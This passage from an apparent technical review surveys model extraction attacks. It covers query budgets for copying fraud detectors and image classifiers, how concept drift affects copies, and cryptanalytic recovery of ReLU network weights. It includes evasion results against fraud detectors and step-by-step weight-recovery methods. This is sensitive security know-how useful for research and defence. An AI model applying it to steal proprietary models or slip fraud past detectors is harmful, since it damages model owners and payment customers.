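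That calculation is optimistic because all the searches start from the same flagged transaction. A detector might flag both large foreign purchases and rapid runs of small ones, and a search that starts from a foreign purchase may never find the other pattern. Flagged transactions are also far too common in the resulting training set, so the substitute may flag too many ordinary transactions unless the copier corrects for this.

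The measured gains on other tabular data are smaller. When Magara and colleagues added boundary searches and more varied inputs to their copying method, keeping the same query budget, the copy's agreement with the original rose by 5.9 points on datasets with numeric features but fell by 1.7 points on categorical data. Their copier also started with at least one real record from every class, whereas a copier with no known example of fraud first has to find one.

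The boundary of a fraud detector is also rarely at a probability of 0.5. Cartella and colleagues explain that a model trained mostly on genuine transactions gives nearly everything a low risk score, so the owner sets the threshold far below 0.5. Their attack software, built mainly for images, used a threshold of 0.5 and did poorly until they gave it the real one. A copier who looks for scores near 0.5 would also search in the wrong place. Halving the gap between an accepted and a flagged transaction avoids this problem because it relies on the target's decisions.

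The rarity of fraud matters much less if the target model is linear and returns exact probabilities. The card data has 30 features, so copying the model with the same algebra used to copy a credit scorer would take 31 well-chosen queries. Rounding the probabilities could make this method fail by turning many of them into 0.00.

### Why a deployed detector is harder to query

The 31-query calculation assumes that the copier can set every feature. In the European data, 28 of the 30 features are anonymized mixtures of the original fields, which nobody could enter on a payment form. Fok and colleagues changed these columns directly to get frauds past their logistic regression, and 34 of the 36 altered frauds (94%) also got past their random forest. Cartella and colleagues could disguise every fraud in their laboratory tests, but only 13.6% of their attempts succeeded against a deployed system.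 These results suggest that performance on a benchmark table can be a poor guide to how a working detector will perform, but the two studies used different data and methods, so the gap between 94% and 13.6% doesn't measure how much protection deployment gives.

Much of a deployed detector's input comes from the account's history. One of Carminati and colleagues' feature sets had 27 features, and only the amount came directly from the transfer. The others included the number of transfers in the past hour, the total sent from the same internet address in the past 30 days, and whether the recipient was new. Their attacker could fully control only the amount and the time, and needed a month of the victim's past transactions to estimate the rest.

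Suppose a copier sends €200 from two accounts, one that often makes payments of that size and one that normally spends €20 at a time. The detector may accept the first payment and flag the second. If the copier doesn't know the accounts' payment histories, it sees two different answers to what looks like the same query. The queries also change those histories, because ten test payments within an hour make an account look unusually busy.

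Made-up records must also be internally consistent. A loan's instalments, for example, must match its size, interest rate and term, or the lender's system may reject the application before the model scores it. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) searched for records that would change a model's decisions on Lending Club loans. They had 3.7 successful records left on average when they ignored such rules during the search and discarded invalid records afterwards, compared with 2,832 when they enforced the rules during the search and left alone the fields a borrower can't change. Their experiment concerned evasion, but a copier who ignores the rules could also waste most of their queries.

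*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes what a card fraudster can realistically learn. The fraud detection system combines hand-written rules with a trained classifier, and either can block a payment. The fraudster sees only whether the payment went through, so a decline may come from a rule and reveal nothing about the classifier. Every query is a real transaction. Ten thousand payments of $1 would put $10,000 through the cards, whereas Balsamo estimates $50 for the same number of queries.

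A decline may also block the card. If it always does, collecting 100 flags uses up 100 cards, whether the copier submits 58,000 random transactions or searches near the boundary with 780. Each new card has a different account history, which can move the boundary mid-search. Lunghi and colleagues call substitute-based attacks "extremely hard to apply" to card fraud, mainly because outsiders can rarely get labelled transactions. In separate work on attacks against fraud detectors, Lunghi found that naive random sampling did better than every other method tested once the tests reflected card-fraud conditions.

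These obstacles are much smaller for a merchant that buys fraud scores from an outside service. If the merchant supplies every feature and receives a numerical score, copying the detector is much like copying a credit scorer. The history features remain a problem if the service computes them from its own records.

### Drift, retraining and the life of a copy

Fraudsters keep changing their methods and customers change how they spend, so the relationship between a transaction's features and whether it is fraudulent changes too. This is called concept drift, and owners respond by retraining their detectors on recent data.

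A copy used to catch fraud will lose task accuracy as fraud changes, just as the original would without retraining. If the copy is used to predict the target's decisions, its agreement with the target can drop as soon as the owner retrains the target or changes its threshold, even if fraud hasn't changed.

Carminati and colleagues provide some evidence on how long a substitute stays useful. They trained one substitute on transactions from January 2012 to August 2013 and another on the 2014–15 data used to train the target detectors. They used each substitute to choose frauds to send in February 2015, about 18 months after the older data ended. The table shows the share of those frauds that the target missed when the attacker planned 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim.

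| Target detector | Substitute trained on 2012–13 data | Substitute trained on 2014–15 data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63% | 57% |
| Neural network | 85% | 89% |
| XGBoost | 80% | 76% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 99% |
| Active learning (retrained on analysts' feedback) | 54% | 45% |
| Banksealer | 95% | 94% |

The older substitute did at least as well against five of the six detectors. But this is weak evidence that copies last, because Carminati and colleagues removed the real frauds from both datasets and added synthetic ones. Their test could capture changes in customers' habits but not new kinds of fraud. Neither substitute was trained on the target's answers, so the experiment also doesn't show how much agreement a true copy would lose when the target changed.

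A copy could miss more of the target's flags each time the owner retrains the target. Suppose the copy catches 90% of the flags, and each retraining replaces a fifth of them with new ones. If the copy's misses are spread evenly and it catches none of the new flags, its recall falls to 72% after one retraining and 58% after two. Two retrainings would take two months if the owner retrained monthly and two years if the owner retrained annually. The copy is easier to repair if the owner only changes the threshold. For example, if the new threshold halves the number of flags, a copy that ranks transactions by risk may only need a new cutoff, which should take far fewer queries than making a new copy.

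Retraining can also interfere with the copying itself. At 100 queries a day, collecting 10,000 answers takes 100 days. If the owner retrains every month, those answers come from at least four versions of the detector, and the substitute learns a mixture of them.

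## Copying small image classifiers

Anyone can train an image classifier on public pictures and then try to copy it, so researchers have published far more query counts for these models than for fraud detectors. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 38 attacked a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, frogs and trucks, and 21 attacked one trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. MNIST classifiers are easier to copy. For example, one attack that used noise as its queries worked on them but failed on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

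Most of the CIFAR-10 targets in the experiments below classify 92% to 97% of test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Between 2017 and 2026, copying methods changed mainly in where the copier got its pictures.

### Choosing photographs to send

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute for the target model so they could practise attacks on it. They altered pictures slightly until the substitute got them wrong, then tried the same pictures on the target. *DeepTracer* (2025), a paper on tracing stolen models, groups their copying method with others that start from a small seed set of training images. The copier trains a rough substitute on the seeds and uses its weights to work out which small change to each picture would most affect the substitute's answer. The copier then makes that change and asks the target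 to label the result; the method needs no other output from the target. If every round adds one altered copy of each picture, 100 seeds become 6,400 pictures in six rounds.

Even with many queries, the altered pictures may not fool the target. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, reran the method on CIFAR-10 with 150,000 label-only queries, and at most 11% of the altered pictures fooled the target. With their own method, which starts from generated pictures, 71% did.

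Knockoff Nets (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) showed that the copier doesn't need images like those the classifier was trained on. The copier sends photographs of anything from a large public collection, and can use reinforcement learning to favor the kinds that have improved the substitute most. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no bicycle class, but it might give a photograph of a bicycle a 60% probability of being a truck and 25% of being an automobile. The copier can learn something from these probabilities about how the classifier recognizes both.

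From a label alone, the attacker would learn only that the target classified the bicycle as a truck. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Atli and colleagues, reported by Oliynyk and colleagues in *Attackers Can Do Better*, a substitute trained with 100,000 unrelated photographs reached 88.2% accuracy using the target's probabilities and 53.6% using only its labels. The target scored 94.6%. Using more photographs can also compensate for their being unrelated. Correia-Silva and colleagues reached 90.0% with 269,000 pictures of the right kind of subject and 94.0% with 3.4 million unrelated ones, against a target that scored 95.3%.

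ActiveThief (Pal and colleagues, 2020) tries to send fewer photographs by choosing them better, for example by picking those the substitute classifies with the least confidence, as Tramèr and colleagues had done with tabular data. Using unrelated photographs on a CIFAR-10 target, ActiveThief reached 77.3% agreement from 10,000 probability outputs and 64.2% from 10,000 labels. Agreement rose to 78.4% with 30,000 labels and 85.0% with 120,000.

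A substitute model's uncertainty is useful for choosing queries only after the substitute has learned something about the target. When Oliynyk and colleagues added uncertainty-based selection to a copying method that used generated images, agreement between the substitute and the target changed by between −2.2 and +3.1 percentage points at budgets of 1,000 and 5,000 queries. At 10,000 queries, the selection raised agreement by 3.3 to 5.2 points.

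### Learning from pictures without sending them

Jagielski and colleagues used a different training method, MixMatch, to copy a model with few queries. Their copier had all of the target's training pictures but not the labels. In MixMatch, the substitute predicts labels for the pictures the copier hasn't sent to the target, then trains on those predictions along with the target's answers for the rest. The table compares MixMatch with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits photographed from the street. Each cell gives task accuracy, then agreement. The target returned probabilities, and its accuracy was 95.75% on CIFAR-10 and 97.36% on SVHN.

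| Pictures and training | 250 queries | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 53.4% / 53.6% | 73.5% / 74.0% | 86.5% / 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 88.0% / 88.8% | 90.6% / 91.4% | 93.3% / 94.0% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 79.3% / 79.5% | 89.5% / 89.9% | 94.3% / 94.7% |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.8% / 96.4% | 96.9% / 97.5% | 97.1% / 97.6% |

With MixMatch, 250 queries did better than 4,000 without it on both collections, so the unlabelled pictures were worth more than 3,750 queries.

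Extra queries can't remove every disagreement between a substitute and its target. Jagielski and colleagues trained substitutes with the target's exact training set and settings, using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. These substitutes agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images. Using the same random starting weights and the same order of training pictures as well raised agreement only to 93.7%. The remaining differences came from tiny variations in how graphics chips do arithmetic, which were enough to make training produce a different model.

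The target's mistakes are still the hardest part to copy. In one of Oliynyk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a substitute trained on 45,000 original images reproduced 98.4% of the target's correct answers but only 21.1% of its errors. Copying the errors too requires calculating the target's weights, which researchers have done for small digit classifiers.

### Generating every picture

Public photographs may be of little use for copying a classifier of medical scans or factory defects. Two methods published in 2021, *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME, by Truong and colleagues) and MAZE (by Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi), use no real pictures. The copier trains the substitute together with a second network, the generator, which turns random numbers into pictures. Each round of training has four steps.

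1. The generator makes a batch of pictures.
2. The copier sends them to the target and records the answers.
3. The copier adjusts the substitute to bring its answers closer to the target's.
4. The copier adjusts the generator so that its next pictures make the two models disagree more.

Write T for the target, S for the substitute, G for the generator, z for the random numbers and D for a measure of the difference between two answers. The generator tries to increase, and the substitute to reduce, the same quantity:

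E[ D( T(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ]

The substitute keeps learning because the generator it competes with moves on to new images once the substitute and the target model agree on the old ones.

The method takes so many queries because the copier has to adjust the generator. To do this, the copier needs to know how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed slightly. The copier can use the substitute's weights to calculate how its output would change, but has to query the target with altered pictures to learn how the target's output would change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Testing them one at a time would take 3,072 extra queries per picture, or nearly 800,000 for a batch of 256. The early methods saved queries by estimating the effect from a few random changes to the whole picture. These estimates are noisy, so the generator improves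 slowly and needs many rounds.

The generator also starts with random weights, so its first images look like static. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, call this the "cold start" problem and estimate that it wastes thousands of queries. With few queries, the generator may never get past this stage. Shi and colleagues gave five generator-based methods 5,000 label-only queries each on CIFAR-10, and the substitutes scored between 10.5% and 12.6%, little better than guessing.

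With enough queries, generators can work well. In Oliynyk and colleagues' tables, runs of 20 million to 30 million queries with probability outputs reached accuracies of 88.1% to 94.0%. For one of these runs, the tables also list 92.1% agreement between the substitute, which was 88.5% accurate, and its target, which was 93.0% accurate. Twenty million queries is 400 for every picture in the CIFAR-10 training set.

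The estimates are even harder when the target returns only labels, because a slight change to a picture usually leaves the label the same. Later methods avoided this problem by training the generator on the copier's own models, as *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) describes. Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) trained several substitutes and trained the generator to produce pictures on which they disagreed. If two substitutes give different answers, at least one of them must differ from the target, so the picture is worth a query. Finding such pictures takes no queries. The best label-only result from generated pictures in Oliynyk and colleagues' table is 87.9%, with eight million queries.

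It is also hard to know when to stop these attacks. Every change to the generator changes the pictures the substitute learns from, so the substitute's accuracy on real pictures swings up and down. When Nguyen and colleagues ran Rosenthal and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, the substitute scored 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. A copier with no real pictures can't tell which version is better. Nguyen and colleagues trained their generator to change less from round to round, which made the substitute's accuracy steadier and improved it by up to 10.3% over the earlier method.

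### From millions of queries to thousands

In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) returned to real photographs. Their method, E3, draws its queries from ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A language model compares the names of these classes with those of the target's classes, and the copier takes more photographs from classes with similar names. The substitute trains mostly on shrunken photographs, which reduces computation.

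Zhu and colleagues compared E3 with five earlier methods, using the target model's probability outputs. DFME and IDEAL train generators, but IDEAL needs no extra queries to do so because it relies on the substitute's uncertainty. CloudLeak and SPSG slightly alter real photographs, and Marich selects photographs in stages. The table gives task accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

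| Method | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 20 million | 40.6% | 7.3% |
| IDEAL | 250,000 (300,000 for CIFAR-100) | 65.2% | 19.1% |
| CloudLeak | 500,000 | 87.7% | 53.9% |
| SPSG | 5 million | 88.1% | 62.4% |
| Marich | 100,000 | 90.7% | 69.5% |
| E3 | 100,000 | 94.4% | 72.3% |
| The target itself | | 95.0% | 77.3% |

E3 beat DFME by 54 points on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the queries. The saving in queries is real, but the 54-point lead depends on DFME's score of only 40.6%. Other published generator runs that used probability outputs and at least 20 million queries scored 88.1% or more, and E3's lead over 88.1% is about six points. Zhu and colleagues call the setting data-free because the copier has no CIFAR-10 pictures, but it does have more than a million real photographs.

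Choosing photographs by class name raised accuracy by only 0.37 points over drawing ImageNet photographs at random. Rescaling the target's probabilities helped more. A classifier often puts nearly all of its confidence in one class, which hides how it ranks the others. The copier can spread the probabilities out by raising each to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose the target returns 0.98 for cat, 0.019 for dog and 0.001 for truck. At a temperature of 10, these become about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, so the substitute has to learn that the picture looks more like a dog than a truck.

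Jagielski and colleagues had already used a temperature of 1.5 to copy a model through its interface in 2019, although Zhu and colleagues present theirs as the first use of temperature for this purpose. E3 used a temperature of 1,000, but accuracy stopped improving above about 10. The method also needs precise probabilities, because if the target rounded them to two decimal places, the truck's 0.001 would become zero and no temperature could recover it.

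Shi and colleagues returned to generated pictures but did not train a generator. They used Stable Diffusion, a public model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The copier prompts the model with "a photo of a" frog, truck and so on, collects 200,000 pictures, shrinks them to CIFAR-10 size, and trains the substitute to predict the class each picture was meant to show. It then sends some of the pictures to the target, once each, and trains the substitute on the labels the target returns.

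| Queries | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 81.5% | 84.2% | 87.8% |

The target's accuracy was 93.9%. In one place the paper gives 87% for 5,000 queries, which is inconsistent with its 84.2% for 10,000. When the target returned probabilities, 5,000 queries gave 88.8%, which was higher than the result with 200,000 labels. Without the first stage of training, 5,000 labels gave only 47.9%.

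The substitute in the first column had never seen an answer from the target, so it had copied nothing. It must still agree with the target on at least 74.5% of the test pictures, because the two models have accuracies of 80.6% and 93.9%. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report agreement, so it's hard to tell how much of the target's particular behavior either method copied.

Oliynyk and colleagues do report it, and they varied the number of queries and the source of the pictures separately. In the experiments below, the target returned only labels and was 93.6% accurate. The substitute had already learned general visual features from ImageNet. The copier used pictures from the original CIFAR-10, from CINIC-10 (a harder collection with the same ten classes), or from Stable Diffusion. Each cell gives accuracy, then agreement.

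| Queries | CIFAR-10 pictures | CINIC-10 pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% / 82.5% | 71.3% / 71.5% | 66.1% / 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% / 88.5% | 82.2% / 82.2% | 69.4% / 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% / 91.0% | 84.8% / 84.7% | 73.7% / 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% / 92.4% | 87.3% / 87.5% | 76.3% / 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% / 93.4% | 89.4% / 89.6% | 77.1% / 77.3% |

Five thousand queries with CINIC-10 pictures produced a better copy than 45,000 with generated ones. Selecting the generated pictures more carefully raised agreement to 78.6% at 10,000 queries, higher than any earlier attack in the comparison that used unrelated photographs and fewer than 20,000 queries. But the best agreement with 45,000 queries was still only about 79%, below the 87.9% that an older method reached with eight million.

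The substitute's starting weights mattered about as much as the pictures did. With 1,000 generated pictures, a smaller substitute that started from random weights reached 24.6% agreement with the same target, compared with 66.3% for the substitute in the table. Some of that gap may be due to its smaller size.

A copier using generated pictures may also greatly overestimate how good the copy is. After 10,000 queries, the substitute in the last column scored 95.1% on generated pictures set aside for checking but 73.7% on real ones. With CINIC-10 pictures, the copier would underestimate the copy, which scored 70.3% on the copier's own check and 84.8% on the CIFAR-10 test.

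### What the copier already knew

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that many attacks need few queries more because of the pictures the copier already has than because of the attack method. They gave copiers random, unlabelled subsets of the target's own CIFAR-10 training pictures and had them query the target once for each picture. With 10% of the pictures, or 5,000 queries, the substitute reached 79.2% accuracy. With half of them, it reached 92.1%, compared with the target's 95.5%.

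The copier could then fill the rest of the budget with other pictures, such as photographs from a different collection. This raised performance by up to 50% for a copier that held 1% of the training pictures, but by at most 1.4% for one that held half of them.

Shafran and colleagues also replaced the target's answers with the true labels. Substitutes trained on the target's probabilities, the target's labels and the true labels learned at about the same speed and reached nearly the same accuracy. They conclude that a copier with the right pictures uses the target as a labelling service, and may be overpaying for it. They estimate that having people label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would cost $2,000 to $2,400. A copier who sends 20 million generated pictures spends less than that only if each query costs less than about a hundredth of a cent. At a tenth of a cent, the price in the earlier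 bird example, the bill would be $20,000.

The argument is about task accuracy. A substitute can't learn the target's mistakes from true labels, so a copier who wants high agreement with the target still needs to query it. The argument also depends on labels being cheap, and Shafran and colleagues accept that some images, such as medical ones, cost much more to label.

Their more general claim is that a copier needs either the right pictures or a very large number of queries. The later results contradict a literal reading of this claim. E3's copier had no CIFAR-10 pictures and came within a point of the target with 100,000 queries, which would cost $100 at a tenth of a cent each. Shi and colleagues' copier had no real pictures and reached 84.2% with queries that would cost $10 at the same price.

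Both copiers relied on a lot of prior knowledge, though. ImageNet contains many pictures of animals and vehicles, and Stable Diffusion had learned what a frog looks like from a vast number of captioned pictures. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, that knowledge accounted for 80.6 points of accuracy and the 10,000 queries for another 3.6. The recent work therefore supports the core of the objection, since most of the accuracy still comes from prior knowledge. But it weakens the objection's conclusion about cost, because that knowledge is now free to download for everyday subjects.

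Pictures from other sources may not be enough to copy a classifier of specialized subjects. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) tests this with a classifier of PathMNIST, a collection of small microscope pictures of tissue in nine classes. The copier sent it everyday photographs and microscope pictures from a different collection. The copies reached 37.1% accuracy when trained on the classifier's probabilities and 40.2% when trained on its labels. Both results are poor, though well above the 11% expected from guessing.

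### Larger pictures, more classes and pretrained targets

There is much less evidence for larger images or more than ten classes. In the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, 45 of the 47 papers study MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only eight study CIFAR-100.

In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues copied the largest target in these studies so far, a classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. It sorted 224 × 224 pixel images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They had the ImageNet training photographs, and they counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the model's top five. The target scored 97.2%, while the substitute scored 86.2% with about 130,000 queries and 94.3% with 1.3 million. The substitute's top-five agreement with the target was 88.2% and 96.2%, respectively.

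They also trained the same substitutes on ImageNet's own labels, which gave 85.1% and 93.7%. Training on the target's answers therefore gave better results than training on the true labels, by about one percentage point at the smaller budget and half a point at the larger one. This is a small exception to Shafran and colleagues' finding that the two are equally useful, and the target in this case had far more training data than the copier.

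More classes seem to make copying harder, even when the images stay small. With label-only answers, Shi and colleagues' method reached 60.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 150,000 queries, against the target's 79.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached 46.0% from 200,000 queries, against the target's 64.6%. This is partly because the same number of queries gives fewer answers per class. For CIFAR-100, 150,000 queries is 1,500 per class, which would take only 15,000 queries on CIFAR-10. When the target returned probabilities, the two scores rose to 72.3% and 58.5%, closing much of the gap.

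Copying a classifier of larger pictures doesn't necessarily take more queries. Shi and colleagues also copied classifiers of 256 × 256 pictures from ten-class subsets of ImageNet. For one subset, ImageSquawk, 30 label-only queries produced a substitute with 73.6% accuracy, against the target's 92.5%. That is only three labels per class, so nearly all of the substitute's accuracy must have come from the generated pictures it had already trained on.

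Many current classifiers are large pretrained vision models that their owners have adapted to a particular task. Thesia and Suthar cite a 2025 analysis by Raj and colleagues, which found that classifiers adapted from vision transformers, a common type of pretrained model, were much easier to copy than older convolutional networks. The proposed explanation is that the copier can start from similar features.

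*Attackers Can Do Better* reports more mixed results for an older type of network. Oliynyk and colleagues compared two targets with the same design, one pretrained on ImageNet and one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The table shows agreement after 45,000 label-only queries.

| Substitute and pictures | Pretrained target | Target trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, CIFAR-10 pictures | 95.4% | 93.4% |
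| Pretrained, generated pictures | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| From scratch, generated pictures | 51.0% | 68.3% |

The pretrained target was easier to copy when the copier had real pictures, but harder when it had generated ones, especially for a substitute that started from random weights. The easier copying with real pictures may have little to do with shared features, because the pretrained target was also more accurate (97.1% against 93.6%), and substitutes copy correct answers more easily than mistakes.

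DiMEx, Thesia and Suthar's own method, attacks pretrained targets with very few queries. It searches for Stable Diffusion images that the target classifies with low confidence, then generates several variations of each. On SVHN, 2,000 queries gave 52.1% agreement, which they report as more than 16% better than the generator-based methods. They describe a search that uses the target's probabilities but call the experiments label-only, so it's unclear whether this result relied on probabilities or only labels. Jagielski and colleagues had reached much higher agreement on SVHN, 89.9%, using real images. They used ordinary training on probability outputs for 1,000 images from their target's training set, although that target was a different network.

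## Recovering network weights exactly

A copier who wants to reproduce the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers can calculate the weights instead of training a substitute. For a logistic regression, this means solving one equation per weight and one for the constant. A neural network needs a different method because its output is not a single straight-line function of its inputs. In one common type, the output consists of straight pieces, and the copier can work out the weights from where those pieces join.

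### Bends and slopes

The networks in question are made of the units that turn negative numbers into zero, known as ReLUs (rectified linear units). A network with one layer of these units between input and output, called a hidden layer, computes

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·max(0, w₂·x + b₂) + … + c

Each term is one neuron. A neuron is off and adds nothing when its total, w·x + b, is negative, and it adds a linear function of the inputs when the total is positive. The output therefore bends only where a neuron switches on or off.

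Take a network with two inputs, u and v, and two neurons:

f(u, v) = 3·max(0, u + 2v − 1) + 2·max(0, −u + v + 4)

The copier knows that there are two neurons but none of the numbers. Keeping v at 0 and raising u gives these outputs.

| u | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

The slope is −2 up to u = 1, then 1 up to u = 4, then 3. One neuron switches at u = 1 and the other at u = 4.

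The copier can find the bends without trying every value of u. Measuring the slope at u = 0 and u = 3 gives two lines, 8 − 2u and 5 + u, which cross at u = 1, where both equal 6. One more query, at u = 1, returns 6 and confirms the bend. If the copier starts with u = 0 and u = 6, the lines cross at u = 2.2, where both equal 3.6, but the target returns 7.2. The range must therefore contain more than one bend, so the copier splits it and tries again. Jagielski and colleagues used this test to locate a bend very precisely with a handful of queries.

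At the first bend, the slope in the u direction changes by 3. The copier then holds u at 1 and varies v, and finds a slope of 2 just below v = 0 and 8 just above it, a change of 6. The other neuron contributes the same slope on both sides, so it cancels out. Each change is an input weight multiplied by the neuron's output weight, so dividing 6 by 3 removes the output weight and shows that this neuron weights v twice as heavily as u. Raising u and v together changes the slope by 9, which is 3 + 6, so the two weights have the same sign. At the second bend, the two changes are both 2, but raising u and v together changes the slope by 0, so those weights are equal in size and opposite in sign.

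Each neuron's total is zero at its bend, so the positions of the bends also give the constants. The two totals are u + 2v − 1 and u − v − 4, each up to a multiplier. The output weight can absorb a positive multiplier, but the sign matters because u − v − 4 and −u + v + 4 are zero on the same line but positive on opposite sides of it.

To find the signs, the copier starts at (3, −1), where both totals and the output are 0, and changes one total at a time. The output stays 0 at (5, −2) but is 6 at (1, 0), so the second neuron is on where u − v is below 4, and its total must be −u + v + 4. For the first neuron, the output is 0 at (2, −2) and 9 at (4, 0), so its sign was already right. The same answers give the output weights, which complete the formula without any training. The first neuron's total is 3 at (4, 0), where the output is 9, so its weight is 3. The second neuron's total is 3 at (1,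 0), where the output is 6, so its weight is 2.

### Queries per weight

Jagielski and colleagues ran this kind of attack on handwritten-digit classifiers with one hidden layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) made the attack more precise and extended it to deeper networks. In the table, 784–32–1 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and one output.

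| Attack | Network | Weights | Queries | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One hidden layer | 12,500 | 150,000 | 12 |
| 2019 | One hidden layer | 100,000 | 1.2 million | 12 |
| 2020 | 784–32–1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 24 |
| 2020 | 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 |
| 2020 | 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 92 |
| 2020 | 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 206 |
| 2020 | 10–10–10–1 | 210 | 66,000 | 312 |

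In the 2019 attack, doubling the number of weights doubled the number of queries. Copying a CIFAR-10 classifier took as many queries as copying a digit classifier of the same size, so the number did not depend on what the network had learned. The copies of the three smaller digit classifiers agreed with their targets on all 10,000 test digits, and the copy of the largest, which had 100,000 weights, disagreed on two.

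However, about one slope measurement in 10,000 went wrong. A single wrong weight also gives the neuron a wrong constant, which affects every answer the neuron contributes to. In the worst case, a 128-neuron network, agreement fell to 80%. Jagielski and colleagues repaired that copy by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and training the few remaining numbers, which raised agreement to 99.75%. By combining calculation and training in this way, they copied a network of 400,000 weights to 99.31% agreement, using 4.8 million queries.

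The 2020 attack used more than twice as many queries as the older method on the 100,000-weight network, but its copy was far more exact. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov calculated that the copy's output could differ from the target's by at most 0.00000004 on any input in the range they checked, compared with about 34 for the older method.

No method can achieve such results for every network. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some specially constructed networks take exponentially many queries to copy. These networks output zero everywhere except in one tiny region, which the copier has to find first. If each input can take p values, copying such a network with 3k hidden neurons takes on the order of pᵏ queries. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so nine neurons could require about 17 million queries, and 30 neurons about 10²⁴. The attacks depend on the fact that trained networks are rarely like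 this.

### Deeper networks

If a network has several hidden layers, the copier recovers them one at a time, starting from the input. After recovering the first layer, the copier can calculate the inputs to the second, treat the remaining layers as a smaller network, and repeat. The 2020 attack did this for networks with up to three hidden layers.

The first difficulty is that bends from every layer are mixed together. In the two-input example, each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line in the plane, and measurements anywhere on that line give the same ratio of weights. A second-layer neuron switches along a line that changes direction whenever it crosses a first-layer bend, so measurements at two points usually disagree. The copier therefore collects many bends and keeps the ratios that recur.

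The copier also can't set the second layer's inputs directly. They are the first layer's outputs, which are never negative and are zero for about half the neurons at any given point. The copier can't recover a weight from a bend where that weight's input is zero, so it has to combine partial results from several bends of the same neuron.

Finding the signs was harder still. The test in the example works only if the copier can set each neuron's total freely, which usually isn't possible after the first layer or two. Where the test didn't work, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try every combination of signs in a layer. This takes very few extra queries, but the computing time grows with the number of combinations, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ of them.

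Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced guessing the neurons' signs with a statistical test. They nudge the input in a direction that changes one neuron's total much more than the others'. The nudge affects the output more if the neuron is on, so comparing opposite nudges at around 200 points shows which one turns the neuron on. The test found the signs in a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.2 million weights, in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. "Polynomial time" means the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each extra neuron.

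That experiment recovered only the signs and assumed that the copier already had the rest. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out that in practice nobody could recover the rest beyond the third layer of such networks. They found that the copier often had too few independent equations for a neuron, and that some bends that seemed to belong to the current layer came from deeper ones. After fixing both problems, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers from start to finish. Each hidden layer had only eight neurons, so the digit network had about 6,700 weights and the CIFAR-10 network about 25,000, over 90% of them in the first layer. In their headline result, the copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

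Small errors grow quickly with depth. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov report that an error of about one part in a million in the first layer became one in 10,000 in the second, which could make the third unrecoverable. They needed a separate procedure to reduce the error in each layer before starting the next.

These attacks also need outputs with many decimal places. In the two-input example, the outputs at u = 0.999, 1 and 1.001 are 6.002, 6 and 6.001. Rounded to two places, all three are 6.00 and the bend disappears. A larger step would help here, but in a network with thousands of neurons it would likely cross several bends at once. The experiments used 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, while many current models use 16-bit numbers, which keep two to four. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a 2026 paper on recovering weights from a chip's power use, considers the query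 attacks inapplicable to its own 16-bit image networks, partly for this reason.

### Labels alone

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov said that returning only the chosen class would easily stop their attack, because slopes can't be measured from labels. But a copier can still use labels to trace the boundary between two classes, which is flat while no neuron switches and usually changes direction where one does. The copier can find a point on the boundary by repeated halving, as with a credit scorer, then follow the boundary to its corners, each of which reveals something about one neuron.

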